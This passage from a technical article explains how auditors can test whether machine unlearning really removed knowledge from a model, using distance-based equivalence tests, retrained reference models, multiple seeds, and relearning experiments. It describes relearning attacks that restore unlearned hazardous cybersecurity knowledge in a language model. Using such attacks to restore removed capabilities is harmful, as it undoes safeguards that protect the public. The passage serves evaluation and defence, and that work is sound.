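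The test fails and the verdict is *undetermined*, because the data are compatible with a true distance of 0.6, which is above the margin. The estimate is close to zero and far from significant, but that isn't enough to show that the representation is gone. Only the upper bound matters, because a true squared distance can't be negative.

These figures match the earlier model with 4,096 dimensions and about 500 prompts per class. The standard error near zero is 0.36, so an estimate of 0.1 has an upper bound of 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.36, or about 0.7. If the same estimate came from 50 prompts per class, the upper bound would be about 6. If the true distance is zero, the auditor needs roughly 900 prompts per class for an 80 percent chance of passing.

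A margin of 0.5 is also lenient because, with Gaussian noise, the best linear probe would still reach an AUC of 0.69 at that distance. Lowering the margin to 0.1 reduces this AUC to 0.59, but the auditor would then need about 4,500 prompts per class for the same chance of passing.

To support a claim that unlearning has erased a representation throughout the model, the model must pass the test at every layer, as with any claim of equivalence. In the speech models, testing only the upper layers would have missed the trace.

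### Why one retrained model isn't enough

If the claim is that the unlearned model is "as if never trained" on the material, its distance should be compared with those of models retrained without the material, instead of with zero. Suppose five retrained models have squared distances of 1.6, 2.3, 1.9, 2.6 and 2.1 between the same two conditions. Their average is 2.1 and their standard deviation is 0.38. If distances are normally distributed across training runs, 95 percent of new retrained models should fall between about 0.9 and 3.3. An unlearned model at 2.8 would be within this range, while one at 0.1 would separate the conditions less than expected of a model that had never seen the material.

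With only the fourth of those models as a reference, the auditor would have had a single value of 2.6 and no idea how much it might vary. The width of the 95 percent range shows how quickly more models help:

| Retrained models | Half-width of the range, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | Can't be estimated |
| 2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |

*AI Engram* (2026) measures the similarity between models retrained from different seeds and uses that score, which is below 1, as the realistic upper limit for an unlearned model's score.

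To judge an unlearning method rather than a single checkpoint, the auditor also needs several original models. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and ran unlearning ten times on each. The variance of the average score follows the formula given earlier for topics and templates, with trained models in place of topics and unlearning runs in place of templates.

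For a method called UNSIR, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. Unlearning one trained model ten times therefore gives a standard error of √(38.6 + 2.3), or 6.4 percentage points, while unlearning ten trained models once each gives √(61.5/10), or 2.5 points. Many papers unlearn only one trained model repeatedly, but extra runs can't remove the variance between trained models. Some methods are deterministic, so repeated runs on one trained model give identical results and make the method look perfectly reliable.

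### When retraining costs too much

Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks in less than one hour on a single A100 GPU. But pretraining a large language model even twice is usually infeasible, and the auditor's alternatives depend on where the knowledge came from.

If the representation came from fine-tuning, only the fine-tuning has to be repeated to make a reference model. Yong and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the released base model again without the examples to be unlearned. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to fine-tune a language model with one billion parameters on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. At that rate, ten reference models would take under two hours.

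If the knowledge came from pretraining, the original model is often the only reference. *POUR* (2025) offers a version of its CKA-based score that uses the original in place of the retrained model. But without a retrained model, the auditor doesn't know how far the unlearned model should have moved from the original. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the original and retrained networks had a CKA of 0.58 on the forgotten class. An unlearned network whose CKA with the original was 0.1 would have moved much too far, although it might look like the most thorough case of forgetting.

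If no reference model exists that was never trained on the knowledge in question, an auditor can partly make up for this by testing the unlearning method on planted knowledge. The auditor fine-tunes some copies of the model on data that includes invented facts and others on the same data without those facts. The auditor then applies the developer's unlearning method to the first group and compares the results with the second, which serves as the reference. This test may overstate how well the method works, because facts from a short fine-tuning run could be easier to remove than knowledge that appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

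Invented facts are also useful as a control within the unlearned model. If the model separates "correct" from "wrong" statements about facts invented after its training, the difference must come from the wording, and the distance measured for the forgotten material probably includes the same artefact.

Without any of these references, the auditor can still report on the outputs and the measured separation, but should not claim that the model resembles one never trained on the material.

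### Knowledge that comes back

The knowledge may still be recoverable even if the true distance is zero. Representations with equal averages can differ in their subgroups or spread. The knowledge may also remain at another layer, or in weights that the unlearned model no longer uses for these prompts.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found signs that unlearned knowledge survives at other layers. They taught two language models facts about fictitious authors in several languages, made them unlearn some of the facts, and compared activations before and after unlearning. Unlearning had mainly changed the later layers and left the earlier ones largely intact. Adding a single direction back to the activations recovered about 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90 percent in the other, without further training. A single direction is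 too little to carry the recovered facts, so they must still have been in the model.

Relearning experiments test the weights more directly. An auditor can fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the others. Testing it on the same facts wouldn't show whether it had retained them, because a model that had never seen them would learn them too. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this split in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, fine-tuned it on 80 percent of them, and tested it on the other 20 percent, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the training questions.

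RMU, a common unlearning method, reduced accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 percent. Fine-tuning then raised accuracy to 54.6 percent on questions left out of the fine-tuning data, reversing about 90 percent of the loss. RMU pushes the model's activations on forgotten material toward one random vector. If it succeeded completely, correct and wrong statements would produce the same activations and the crossnobis distance between them would be zero, although the model could still relearn the facts quickly.

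Xiao and colleagues trace the fragility to the directions along which unlearning acts. In their measurements, unlearning mostly changed the few directions in which activations vary most, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Their theory gives the recovered share as approximately

1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant. If relearning recovers 95 percent of the change along one direction, it recovers only 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

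An unwhitened distance could fall almost to zero after unlearning while small differences remain along low-variance directions, so the whitened distance is the stricter and more informative test of erasure. No published study appears to have compared the two distances on unlearned models.

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text does not contain the forgotten facts. *BLUR* (2025) found that training on loosely related, harmless text restored some of the knowledge, and that text overlapping with the forgotten material restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that an unlearned model should match a model retrained without the knowledge, which should not recover it from the same harmless training.

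Comparisons with retrained models give mixed results. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the proposed method resisted relearning better than its competitors but not as well as retraining. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators, with one attack run for each model. After unlearning a class of handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained model, but with photographs of faces every unlearned model recovered more. The models' behaviour just after unlearning did not predict which result would follow.

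Some unlearning methods do resist relearning. Xiao and colleagues combined three techniques, including one that aims the unlearning at low-variance directions, and limited the rise after relearning to 5.7 percentage points, from 25.9 to 31.6 percent, with almost no loss of general knowledge. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), fine-tuning on some forgotten facts recovered little beyond those facts. Both results cover particular attacks with limited training, and an attacker could train for longer or on better data.

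An auditor who finds a distance near zero should also run a relearning test, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest. If retrained models are available, the auditor should fine-tune them in the same way. If the unlearned model recovers the held-out facts faster than they do, that is evidence that knowledge remains, whatever the distance was.
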